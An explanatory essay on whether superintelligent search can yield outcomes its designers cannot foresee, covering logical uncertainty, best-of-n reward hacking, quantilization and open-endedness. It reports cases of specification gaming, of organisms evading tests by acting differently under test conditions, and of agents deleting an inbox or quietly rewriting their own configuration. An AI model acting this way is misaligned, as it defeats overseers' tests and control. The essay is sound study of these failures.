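# Could a superintelligence that thinks without limit produce outcomes its designers cannot predict?

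## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence is still hypothetical. One worry is that such a system, reasoning and simulating on its own, perhaps for a very long time, might produce answers, plans or effects that none of its designers had pictured, even without malice or malfunction.

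### The argument

Suppose a company asks a superintelligence to design a cheap battery, one that can store a village's solar power overnight at a tenth of today's price. The company supplies chemistry textbooks, price lists and a large computer, and waits. The argument that it cannot foresee what it will get has four steps:

1. The system searches internally. Before it answers, it generates many possible batteries and compares them.
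2. The search has no preset limit. Nobody has told the system to stop after an hour or a million candidates, or to keep to electrochemistry.
3. The designers cannot repeat the search. They lack the time and the memory, and possibly the concepts.
4. So the designers cannot foresee what comes out.

Internal search means generating and comparing possibilities before giving any output. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a small example in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine that starts at 51 and counts upward finds the answer, 81, on its thirty-first try (8 + 1 = 9, and 9 × 9 = 81). Whoever sets this problem knows the exact condition the answer must meet but not the answer itself. The battery request is the same kind of problem, with far more candidates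 and a much vaguer condition.

Much of the battery search would consist of thought experiments. Philosophers use that term for imagined cases, but it can cover any reasoning or simulation that draws a conclusion about a case without observing it. Simulating ten thousand charging cycles of an electrolyte that nobody has mixed is a thought experiment in this broad sense, while charging a real cell in a laboratory is not.

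A search is "unbounded" if no limit is fixed in advance on how long or how deeply the system thinks, or on which subjects it considers. The search is still finite, because a physical machine has limited memory and power and can be switched off. Thinking has no natural stopping point that could serve as a limit, since a reasoner can always learn further logical facts by thinking for longer (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *Logical Induction*, 2016). The freedom to choose subjects may matter more than the time spent thinking. A system that may think about anything might find that the best way to make a cheap battery involves mining law, or a loose phrase in the company's request.

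Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. Getting from step 3 to step 4 requires the assumption that repeating a search is the only way to know anything about its result, which is false even for Turing's simple puzzle. The answer has to be a perfect square, and only seven perfect squares lie between 50 and 200, so a person can rule out 142 of the 149 candidates without trying any. Whether the designers of a superintelligence could do something similar depends on what they want to predict.

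### Actions, outcomes and goals

Actions are the individual things the system does, such as which compound it proposes, which supplier it writes to, and the order in which it tries things. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even when one knows its final goals. One of its examples is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its developers did not know which move it would choose on a given turn, but they expected it to try to win, and it won. Vinge's principle is the claim that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, since otherwise one would be as smart. Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, so his claim is narrower than his title suggests.

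Outcomes are the states of the world that the actions lead to. The company may be fairly confident of getting a battery that meets the specification while having no idea which one. But the outcome also includes everything the specification left out. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener describes a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Anyone could have predicted that the factory would make another bottle, but the owner did not foresee the outcome. With Deep Blue, the outcome was easier to predict than the individual moves. How predictable a system's actions are is therefore a poor guide to how predictable their outcome is.

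A system's goals are what it is actually trying to bring about, which may differ from what anyone asked for. If the company asks for "cheap" but training produces a system that aims at "looks cheap on the evaluation sheet", any forecast based on the company's request starts from the wrong goal. This matters because forecasters usually predict outcomes from goals. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, so a forecaster who knew those values could say a good deal about the resulting world. However, Yampolskiy thinks that in most realistic cases people know the overall goal only in abstract terms, if at all.

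Designers can make some predictions even if they know nothing about an AI's goal. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, pointed out that the laws of physics rule out some futures whatever that goal is. The company can be sure, for example, that its battery will not give back more energy than went in.

### Logical uncertainty

The designers can know every instruction and every number in the machine and still be unsure what it will output. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire, and an onlooker who knows exactly what program it runs. The onlooker may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss that happened out of sight. Or the onlooker may know the input, but nobody has yet worked out what the program does with it, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd.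 No amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed, but the onlooker can work out the digit without observing anything new.

The case of π is an example of logical uncertainty, which means not knowing what follows from facts one already has, because working it out takes too much computation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as "uncertainty about the consequences of your beliefs".

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson argues that much of what we call knowledge is having a method that gives answers in a reasonable amount of time. For example, many people can check in their heads whether 43 × 37 is 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. Most of them get stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two questions have the same content. Aaronson borrows this pair of questions from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker.

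The company RSA Security published a series of challenge numbers, each the product of two large secret primes. One of them, RSA-896, has 270 digits. Its factors never changed, but for well over a decade no outsider could name them. Stephen Weis found both on September 19 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and published them in *RSA-896* (2026). According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of roughly 1,100 graphics processors running for the whole period. The run did not recover a key of the common RSA-2048 size, which is much larger.

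A reader could have worked out something about those factors by hand beforehand. RSA-896 ends in 1, so its two prime factors had to end in 1 and 1, in 3 and 7, or in 9 and 9. (Both end in 9.) Once somebody has the factors, checking them is very easy, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* noted of a smaller number in the series. An answer can therefore be impossible to foresee and very easy to verify. A battery recipe is harder to verify, because someone has to build the battery and wait to see whether it degrades.

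Before a die is thrown, the chance of a six is one in six, and thinking longer doesn't change that. The digits of π are not random, but someone who has not computed a distant digit will put the chance that it is a 7 at one in ten, by the same symmetry argument as for the die. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) treats the 10^100th digit this way. The one in ten measures the thinker's ignorance, and computing the digit changes the probability to zero or one. For a nearer digit, such as the 87,653rd, a laptop can do this almost at once.

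Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, then A implies B, because in logic every statement implies any true statement. A perfect reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any arithmetic.

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their algorithm treats its probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Roughly, the prices count as good if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. An algorithm that meets this standard learns to assign sensible probabilities to the results of long computations, often well before it could carry them out. For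 instance, if a program only ever gives outputs in a certain range, the algorithm learns this in good time. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the researchers call the method impractical. The result is still a serious problem for step 4 of the argument, because it proves that a reasoner can hold well-founded beliefs about a computation that it cannot yet repeat.

Only part of the battery company's ignorance is logical uncertainty. If the system looks up tomorrow's lithium price, nobody can work out that price from the code. Many AI models also choose their words partly at random. Once the inputs and random numbers are fixed, only logical uncertainty remains, because the recipe already follows from the program and the textbooks, just as the two primes followed from RSA-896.

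### Unpredictable until it runs, in practice, or in principle

The mildest form of unpredictability is logical uncertainty, which comes from not having worked out all the consequences of what one already knows. Turing described it decades before the term came into use, when he answered Ada Lovelace's claim that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". A variant of her objection holds that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough, or had done it in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

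The kind of surprise Turing described lasts only until the machine runs. That is harmless for the battery company as long as the output is a document that somebody reads before mixing any chemicals. But if the system orders materials and books factory time as it goes, running it shows the company what it does only as it acts, and the company needed to know beforehand.

Turing also gave a harder case, a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to an untried number. The challenge was for outsiders, since anyone with the program could simply run a copy. But Turing expected the makers of learning machines to be in a somewhat similar position to those outsiders. He wrote that the teacher of such a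 machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour.

Wiener was concerned with unpredictability in practice, given the time and tools that designers actually have. The line beneath his title warns that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers", and his argument depends on those rates. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand every element of any machine they build. But understanding might take longer than the machine takes to act, even generations longer, and criticism would then come too late to be useful. His evidence was checkers programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training, using tactics that might be quite unforeseen. A checkers program is weak evidence about a superintelligence,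 and its defeated programmer could study the lost game at leisure, but the point about timing still applies. It would matter more if machines went on to design faster machines, as the mathematician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge expected.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, objected to Wiener's argument in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes his central claim that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks computers work by magic, but it doesn't answer Wiener, because the programmer has not carried out the derivation. The factors of RSA-896 were likewise "put in" when someone multiplied them,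 but they are still very hard to recover from the product.

Unpredictability in principle is a stronger claim than anything in Turing's or Wiener's remarks, because no amount of time or computing power would remove it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no single algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. This does not settle what designers can establish about the one program they have built. The four-step argument does not need unpredictability in principle and could not support it. Its third step concerns a search that the designers cannot repeat, so the argument can establish at most unpredictability in practice.

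## How search toward a fixed goal finds unforeseen answers

The first step of the argument, internal search, is easiest to follow in a two-player game such as chess. Suppose a program has to choose between moves A and B. A rule gives every position a score, and higher scores are better for the program. Move A captures a rook and leads to a position that scores 5. Move B captures nothing and leads to a position that scores 1. If the program looks no further, it plays A.

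Now the program also considers the opponent's replies. After A the opponent has three sensible replies, which lead to positions scoring 6, 4 and −9. After B the replies lead to 3, 4 and 7. The opponent will pick whichever reply is worst for the program, so A is worth −9 and B is worth 3, and the program plays B. Its goal and scoring rule are the same as before, and it has only looked one move further ahead. But someone who knew the rule and scored only the positions right after A and B would have predicted A.

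A person can easily check six replies by hand, but a chess player has about 35 legal moves a turn, by a common estimate. Looking two moves deep therefore means 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions, four moves deep means 1,500,625, and eight moves deep means more than two trillion. Each extra level can change which move looks best. Good programs skip many of these positions but still examine far more than a person can. The onlooker's uncertainty about the best move is called logical uncertainty, because the rules and the scores already determine the answer and the onlooker just hasn't worked it out.

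### Move 37

Google Research's *AlphaGo* explains that even a computer cannot search every sequence of moves in the board game Go. The AlphaGo system therefore used two neural networks to narrow the search. One selected moves and the other predicted the winner, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. The system learned first from thousands of expert games and then from playing against versions of itself.

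In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators at first thought move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

People often quote the odds of this move as 1 in 10,000. According to a text at Google Arts & Culture, that was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a player would choose it. The figure measures how unusual the move was by human standards, not how likely AlphaGo was to play it. Lee won the fourth game with a move that Google DeepMind gives the same odds, so a strong human can produce this kind of surprise too.

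AlphaGo's builders, like Deep Blue's, had not foreseen the move, but they got the outcome they wanted, a 4–1 win in the match. Hassabis says AlphaEvolve, a newer DeepMind agent that searches through computer code, had its own "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. Such a method, like the factors of RSA-896, is easy to check once found.

### Picking the best of many

Many searches have no opponent. The battery company's system could generate many designs, score each one and return the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method for language models, where it is called best-of-n and n is the number of answers the system draws independently.

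Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is of a kind the designers never thought of, and that this kind scores higher than any other. The search returns a candidate of this kind if it draws at least one. A single draw misses the kind with probability 0.999, and n draws all miss it with probability 0.999^n, so the search returns it with probability 1 − 0.999^n. That is 0.1% for one candidate, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000.

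This makes spot checks unreliable. If the company's engineers read 100 randomly drawn designs before the launch, they have about a 90% chance of seeing none of the unforeseen kind, yet a search through 10,000 will almost certainly return it. A long search is hard to predict mainly for people who don't know what the highest-scoring candidates look like. Someone who knows that this kind exists and scores best can predict the result of that search more easily than the result of a search through 693 candidates, which is close to a coin toss.

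The rare kind of design may simply be a better battery, but it can harm the company if the score omits something the designers care about. Suppose the company scores designs on cost and capacity and forgets fire safety. Ordinary designs score anywhere from 0 to 10, evenly spread, and each is worth exactly what it scores. One design in 1,000 saves money by leaving out the fire barrier. It scores 12 but is worth −50 to the company.

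| Candidates compared | Chance that the unsafe kind wins | Average score of the winner | Average true worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 11.3 | −27.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 12.0 | −50.0 |

The score keeps rising with more search, but the batteries' true worth peaks at about a dozen candidates and then collapses. Anyone who watches only the score will think more search is making the batteries better. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. A search that takes the top score likewise tends to pick a candidate whose score is too high, and more candidates mean more chances to find one.

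True quality doesn't always collapse, though. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns: as the search grows, quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, which they call reward hacking. The pattern the company gets depends on which designs its score misjudges. If the fire risk were just as common among mediocre designs as among the top scorers, a longer search would not increase that risk.

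### Surprises on record

Researchers have met this problem for decades in digital evolution, a family of methods that copy, vary and select programs or designs over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, some with a somersault to gain extra distance. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

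A program called GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. In one trial the software was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. In another trial the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and then it and all the other candidates passed every test.

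In these cases the researchers knew the system's goal exactly, because they had written the scoring rule themselves, but they still did not foresee the outcome. This is a problem for Bostrom's idea of forecasting the world from a superintelligence's values. Sims could be confident that the score would go up, but to know what high-scoring creatures would look like, he would have had to do part of the search himself or notice that falling counts as movement.

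Fixing a flawed scoring function often takes more than one attempt. William Punch and a group of physicists used digital evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next run produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Charles Ofria had a subtler problem with digital organisms that copied themselves. To stop replication rates from rising, he tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that replicated faster than its parent, but after a while the rates rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that did not replicate when those inputs appeared. Switching to random inputs helped only partly, and Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.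 This is the most worrying case in the collection for anyone who hopes to predict a system by testing it first, because the test results were misleading even though the selection process contained no plan to deceive.

A search can also surprise its designers without exploiting a flaw. Another team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot, looking for the fastest one for every combination of the percentages of time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk with all six feet at 0%. The search found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

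Lehman and colleagues picked their 32 accounts from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the accounts show that such things happen but not how often. Their impression is that the most common source of surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. They also warn about hindsight bias, since a falling creature looks like an obvious risk once someone has described it. Most of these surprises were easy to correct, because the researchers could watch a video or read the output, see what was wrong and run the experiment again. The battery company could not start over like this if its system had already begun production.

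### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes the best-known surprise of this kind. In an experiment around 2000, a computer evolved circuits from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, running at 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. The computer set up each candidate circuit in real hardware and measured its output.

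Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so an early version of the experiment that rewarded only oscillation made no progress. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. The search then began to improve the circuits, and 10 of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, which were steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to pass for oscillation. The tracks of the printed circuit board acted as the aerial.

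Retellings tend to embellish the story. In *Superintelligence Now!*, a magazine article from How We Get To Next, the experiment settles on a "reliable sine wave" that turns out to come from the other computers. Bird and Layzell report weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly, alongside oscillators that worked. Some of the working oscillators also depended on their surroundings in odd ways, and a few stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

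The radio is weaker evidence about pure thought than people sometimes claim. Every candidate was a physical circuit exposed to radio waves, so each test brought in information that nobody had entered into the computer. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not practically have found the radio, because programmers must decide beforehand which influences a simulation includes. The experiment still shows that a search can use any feature of its test conditions that raises the score, including features its designers don't know about.

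### A robot case from 2026

Current AI systems also use best-of-n. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested it on a simulated robot, using a model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. The tasks included handling objects near human hands. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

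The researchers deliberately put errors into the scoring simulator. One version misjudged the positions of objects, typically by about 10 centimetres, and two others made the arm respond too strongly or too weakly. In a banana-placing task, the robot completed every attempt, but the share of attempts that broke a safety rule rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. In a group of human-safety tasks, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

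Khattar and colleagues chose these examples because the effect was strong there, and each banana figure comes from ten attempts. Across all 60 cases, more search still helped a little on average. Going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and cut violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the same step cut violations to 4.5%. The simulator's errors therefore removed most of the safety benefit that the extra search could have brought.

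Discarding every movement that the simulator predicts to be unsafe does not solve the problem, because no filter that relies on the simulator's predictions can catch unsafe movements that the simulator rates as safe. The researchers tried this rule on recorded decisions from runs with misjudged positions. The number of decisions in which it chose an unsafe movement that the simulator had rated as safe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The battery company's score similarly fails to detect the risk of fire.

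### Searching less hard

Instead of always taking the top-scoring candidate, a system can choose at random among the good ones, with better odds for higher scores. Khattar and colleagues tried this with 75 candidates. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% and violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%, but the gain was much smaller when the simulator misjudged positions. Designers can also combine several scoring models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that in earlier work this reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

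Quantilization goes further and comes with a guarantee. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designers first choose a distribution of actions they trust, such as those a competent person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The system ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

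If q = 0.01, the system picks from the top 1% of actions. Those actions used to share 1% of the probability and now share all of it, so each is 100 times as likely as before. All other actions now have probability zero. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm times its probability, so if no probability grows by more than a factor of 100, neither does expected harm. In general, the limit is 1/q times the base rate. If the company's own engineers would choose a disastrous design once in a million times, the quantilizer will do so at most once in 10,000. The limit holds even if nobody can tell which designs are disastrous.

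In the battery example, the design without a fire barrier makes up a tenth of the top 1%, so the quantilizer picks it 10% of the time. The average true worth is about 4.0, compared with −50 for the best of 10,000. If the quantilizer picks from the top 10% instead (q = 0.1), it chooses the unsafe design only 1% of the time, and the average worth rises to 8.9. Picking from a larger group is better here, but the company could work that out only if it already knew about the fire risk.

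Short searches have a similar protection. Picking the best of n candidates makes any one candidate at most n times more likely to be chosen than in a single draw, so the best of 100 meets the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Taylor proved that quantilization gets the highest expected score possible under that limit. The protection weakens as n grows, and disappears if n has no limit. This supports the second step of the argument, since the lack of a preset limit removes a safeguard, but it also shows that designers can restore that safeguard.

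The drawback is that the system will rarely do anything brilliant that people would not do. If the trusted distribution were human play and AlphaGo's estimate for move 37 were right, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have played that move with a probability of at most 1 in 100. A quantilizer based on human behavior will never take an action that people would never take, because that action's probability starts at zero.

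The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If the engineers would choose a disastrous design once in 200 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose one up to 50% of the time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that there must be a limit on how much benefit the score can leave out. Otherwise, people's behaviour might be safe on average only because a few hugely beneficial actions make up for harmful ones, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

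Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, with human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. In one task, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the real aim was to stay up and move ahead. A system trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the real aim than the maximizers. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

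A system that acts many times raises a harder problem, because the limit applies to a single choice. Two successive choices with q = 0.01 can make a particular pair of actions 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as before, and with five choices the factor is ten billion. This matters when actions are harmful in combination, as when the battery system places lithium orders that might each be ordinary but together might corner the market. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later extended the method with an efficient algorithm for sequences of decisions, but it relies on a cost-independence assumption, which the lithium orders violate. The company could restore the original limit by applying quantilization once, to whole plans, but it would then need a distribution over whole plans that it trusts.

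## Search without a fixed goal

When a search aims at a fixed score, a forecaster can at least expect the score to rise, as Sims could with his simulated creatures. If the battery company instead gave its system no specification and asked it to keep inventing things, each building on the last, the forecaster would have no target to base a prediction on. The first invention might be a battery, the fortieth a way of making glass, and the four-hundredth something nobody has a name for.

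*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes directed search from open-ended search. In a directed search, the designers define a score for the result they want. In an open-ended search, they set up conditions that they hope will lead to creative results, such as rules about which products survive and get copied, and see what comes out. Open-ended search is modeled on biological evolution, which rewarded only survival and reproduction but produced human intelligence, among many other things.

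### What "open-ended" means

The most widely used formal definition of open-endedness comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). A system generates a sequence of products. An observer studies the first t products, then uses a statistical model to predict a later one, number T. A loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how bad that prediction is. The observer must choose the loss beforehand, without knowing the system, and this choice determines which features of a product are worth predicting.

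The system is open-ended for this observer if and only if two conditions hold, where E stands for the average over anything random:

- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning now, then however hard some future product is to predict, a harder one comes later.
- **Learnability:** for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more products the observer has studied, the better the prediction of any given future one.

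A system can be unpredictable without being open-ended. A television that shows only random static fails the novelty condition. Nobody can predict the next picture, but once the observer has learned that every dot is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than the next one. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the observer may keep seeing novelty, but the system fails the learnability condition because earlier channels give no clue to the next one.

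AlphaGo qualifies as open-ended, according to Hughes and colleagues, if the products are the successive versions of the program during training. Later versions found moves that experts would rarely play, such as the famous move 37, and people who studied the program's games played better against it. But whether AlphaGo qualifies depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in any version, while an average player would at some point stop learning from them. AlphaGo's goal throughout was to win, but the definition concerns only what an observer can predict, so a system with a fixed goal can still be open-ended.

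Another of their examples is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. In some tasks it has to find out by trial and error which objects combine into a new one. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained it on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). An automatic curriculum kept choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. Someone watching the training would keep seeing new skills, and the progression from simple to complex tasks would help them guess what came next.

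But the novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network. They call AdA "finitely open-ended", with a horizon of about one month, and expect that with ten times the computing power it would almost certainly stop qualifying. This matters for the second step of the four-step argument, because removing a system's time limit doesn't guarantee endless surprises if the system may run out of new things to find.

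### How far ahead the observer looks

The two conditions are easy to meet, as a made-up formula shows. Suppose an observer tries to predict a product T − t products ahead, and the loss is the share of its features that the observer gets wrong. If the expected loss is 1 − 2^−(T−t), it is 0.5 for one product ahead, 0.75 for two, 0.97 for five, and 0.999 for ten.

The loss grows with T and shrinks as t grows, so the system meets both the novelty and learnability conditions. For product 100, an observer who has studied 90 products has a loss of 0.999, and one who has studied 99 has a loss of 0.5. The system stays open-ended forever, but an observer who keeps studying always gets half of the next product right. Whether the battery company can predict such a system depends on whether it needs to know about the next invention or one ten steps ahead.

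A loss can also keep rising forever without becoming large. If every loss in the example is divided by 100, both conditions still hold, but the observer never gets more than 1% of any product wrong, no matter how far ahead it lies. So a system can fully meet the formal definition of open-endedness and still be almost entirely predictable in practice.

### Safety checks that expire

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) build a safety argument on this definition. An overseer who has seen the products so far estimates the expected harm of a future one, and accepts it if the estimate is no higher than a set threshold. They say safety certification fails over time if one product passes and a later one's expected harm exceeds the threshold. The battery company might be right to approve invention 5 but badly wrong to assume that invention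 50 is safe. They conclude that one test before launch cannot settle whether such a system is safe, and that oversight has to continue while it runs.

That advice is sensible, but their formula describes a milder problem than the words suggest. Both harm estimates use what the overseer knows at time t, so the overseer already rates the later product as too risky and can refuse to approve it. The formula doesn't cover the dangerous case, in which the overseer rates a product as safe and it turns out not to be.

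Sheth and colleagues' argument for unpredictability also has a gap. They assume that a lower loss means the observer had given the actual product a higher probability. This is true for a single prediction under the usual loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what happened. They then infer that a later product with a higher *expected* loss must have a lower *expected* probability. This does not follow in general, as a small example shows.

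Suppose the observer thinks the next invention will be one of eight designs, all equally likely. Whichever design appears, the observer gave it a probability of 1/8, so the expected probability is 0.125 and the loss, in base 2, is 3 bits. For a later invention, the observer correctly gives one design a probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly over 1,024 alternatives. The loss is 1 bit half the time and 11 bits the other half, for an average of 6 bits. The expected loss has doubled, and the expected probability has also roughly doubled, to about 0.25.

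The gap is a limited problem, because the novelty condition already states that some later products are harder to predict on average. But it affects what kind of surprise to prepare for. Average loss can rise because of occasional extreme surprises, even while the most likely product becomes easier to guess. A company in that position would guess the next product correctly about half the time and have almost no idea what to expect otherwise.

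A more serious weakness is that much of the conclusion follows from the definition. Sheth and colleagues call open-ended systems "intrinsically unpredictable", but a system counts as open-ended only if it becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks. Only observation can show whether a real machine behaves this way and for how long, and AdA did so for about a month.

Harm is not part of the definition. A system that composed ever stranger piano music might meet both conditions without exceeding a sensible harm threshold. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that a failure of alignment, meaning the fit between a system's behaviour and human values, cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone. They also argue that open-ended AI is harder to forecast because it has no fixed objective. Many such systems may lack a fixed objective, but this is an extra assumption, as AlphaGo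 shows.

Their evidence from deployed AI is mixed. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's email inbox after a routine that shortens the agent's working memory had dropped an instruction to ask first. This was an ordinary fault in a long-running program, and the deletion was not novel. Another reported case fits the argument better. An OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Any safety test before the job first ran was done on a somewhat different agent.

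### Control against creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues made an earlier case that relies less on a formal definition. They distinguish between what a designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In directed search, the designer usually rewards the desired result directly, such as accuracy in a classifier. In open-ended search, the designer guesses which conditions will lead to something good and rewards those, and the agents may end up with goals that match neither the reward nor the designer's hopes. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction and produced people who want sex but use birth control.

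Open-ended search is unpredictable in a way that best-of-n and quantilization are not, because with those methods the designers know what the search is selecting for. If an open-ended search produces agents, the designers may be unable to predict the agents' goals, and then they can't use those goals to predict outcomes. Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every departure from the designers' goals as bad. They think much of what people value, such as justice and art, exists because humans stopped simply serving evolution's reward.

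Tighter control can slow progress. In one thought experiment, two societies are trying to develop a particular technology. In the first, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the second, a central agency assigns the topics and restricts what scientists may tell each other. The second society might make very little progress, while the first might discover new weapons along the way.

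Attempts to steer open-ended processes have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and a breeding experiment made foxes tame in only 30 generations, even though nobody had directed the evolution of the wild animals. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve a problem there, the toads caused ecological havoc and didn't solve it. One likely reason is that breeders can inspect each generation before choosing the parents of the next, which nobody could do with the toads.

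Ecoffet and colleagues also suspect that open-ended searches may have large-scale regularities that people could predict even when they cannot predict the details. To test this, they propose running a search for a while, copying it, letting the copies continue with different random numbers, and measuring how far they drift apart. If the copies kept producing similar results, designers could forecast the outcome even if they could not forecast the steps. They offer few confident recommendations and say that the existing evidence does not settle whether control and creativity can be reconciled.

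### Systems from 2025 and 2026

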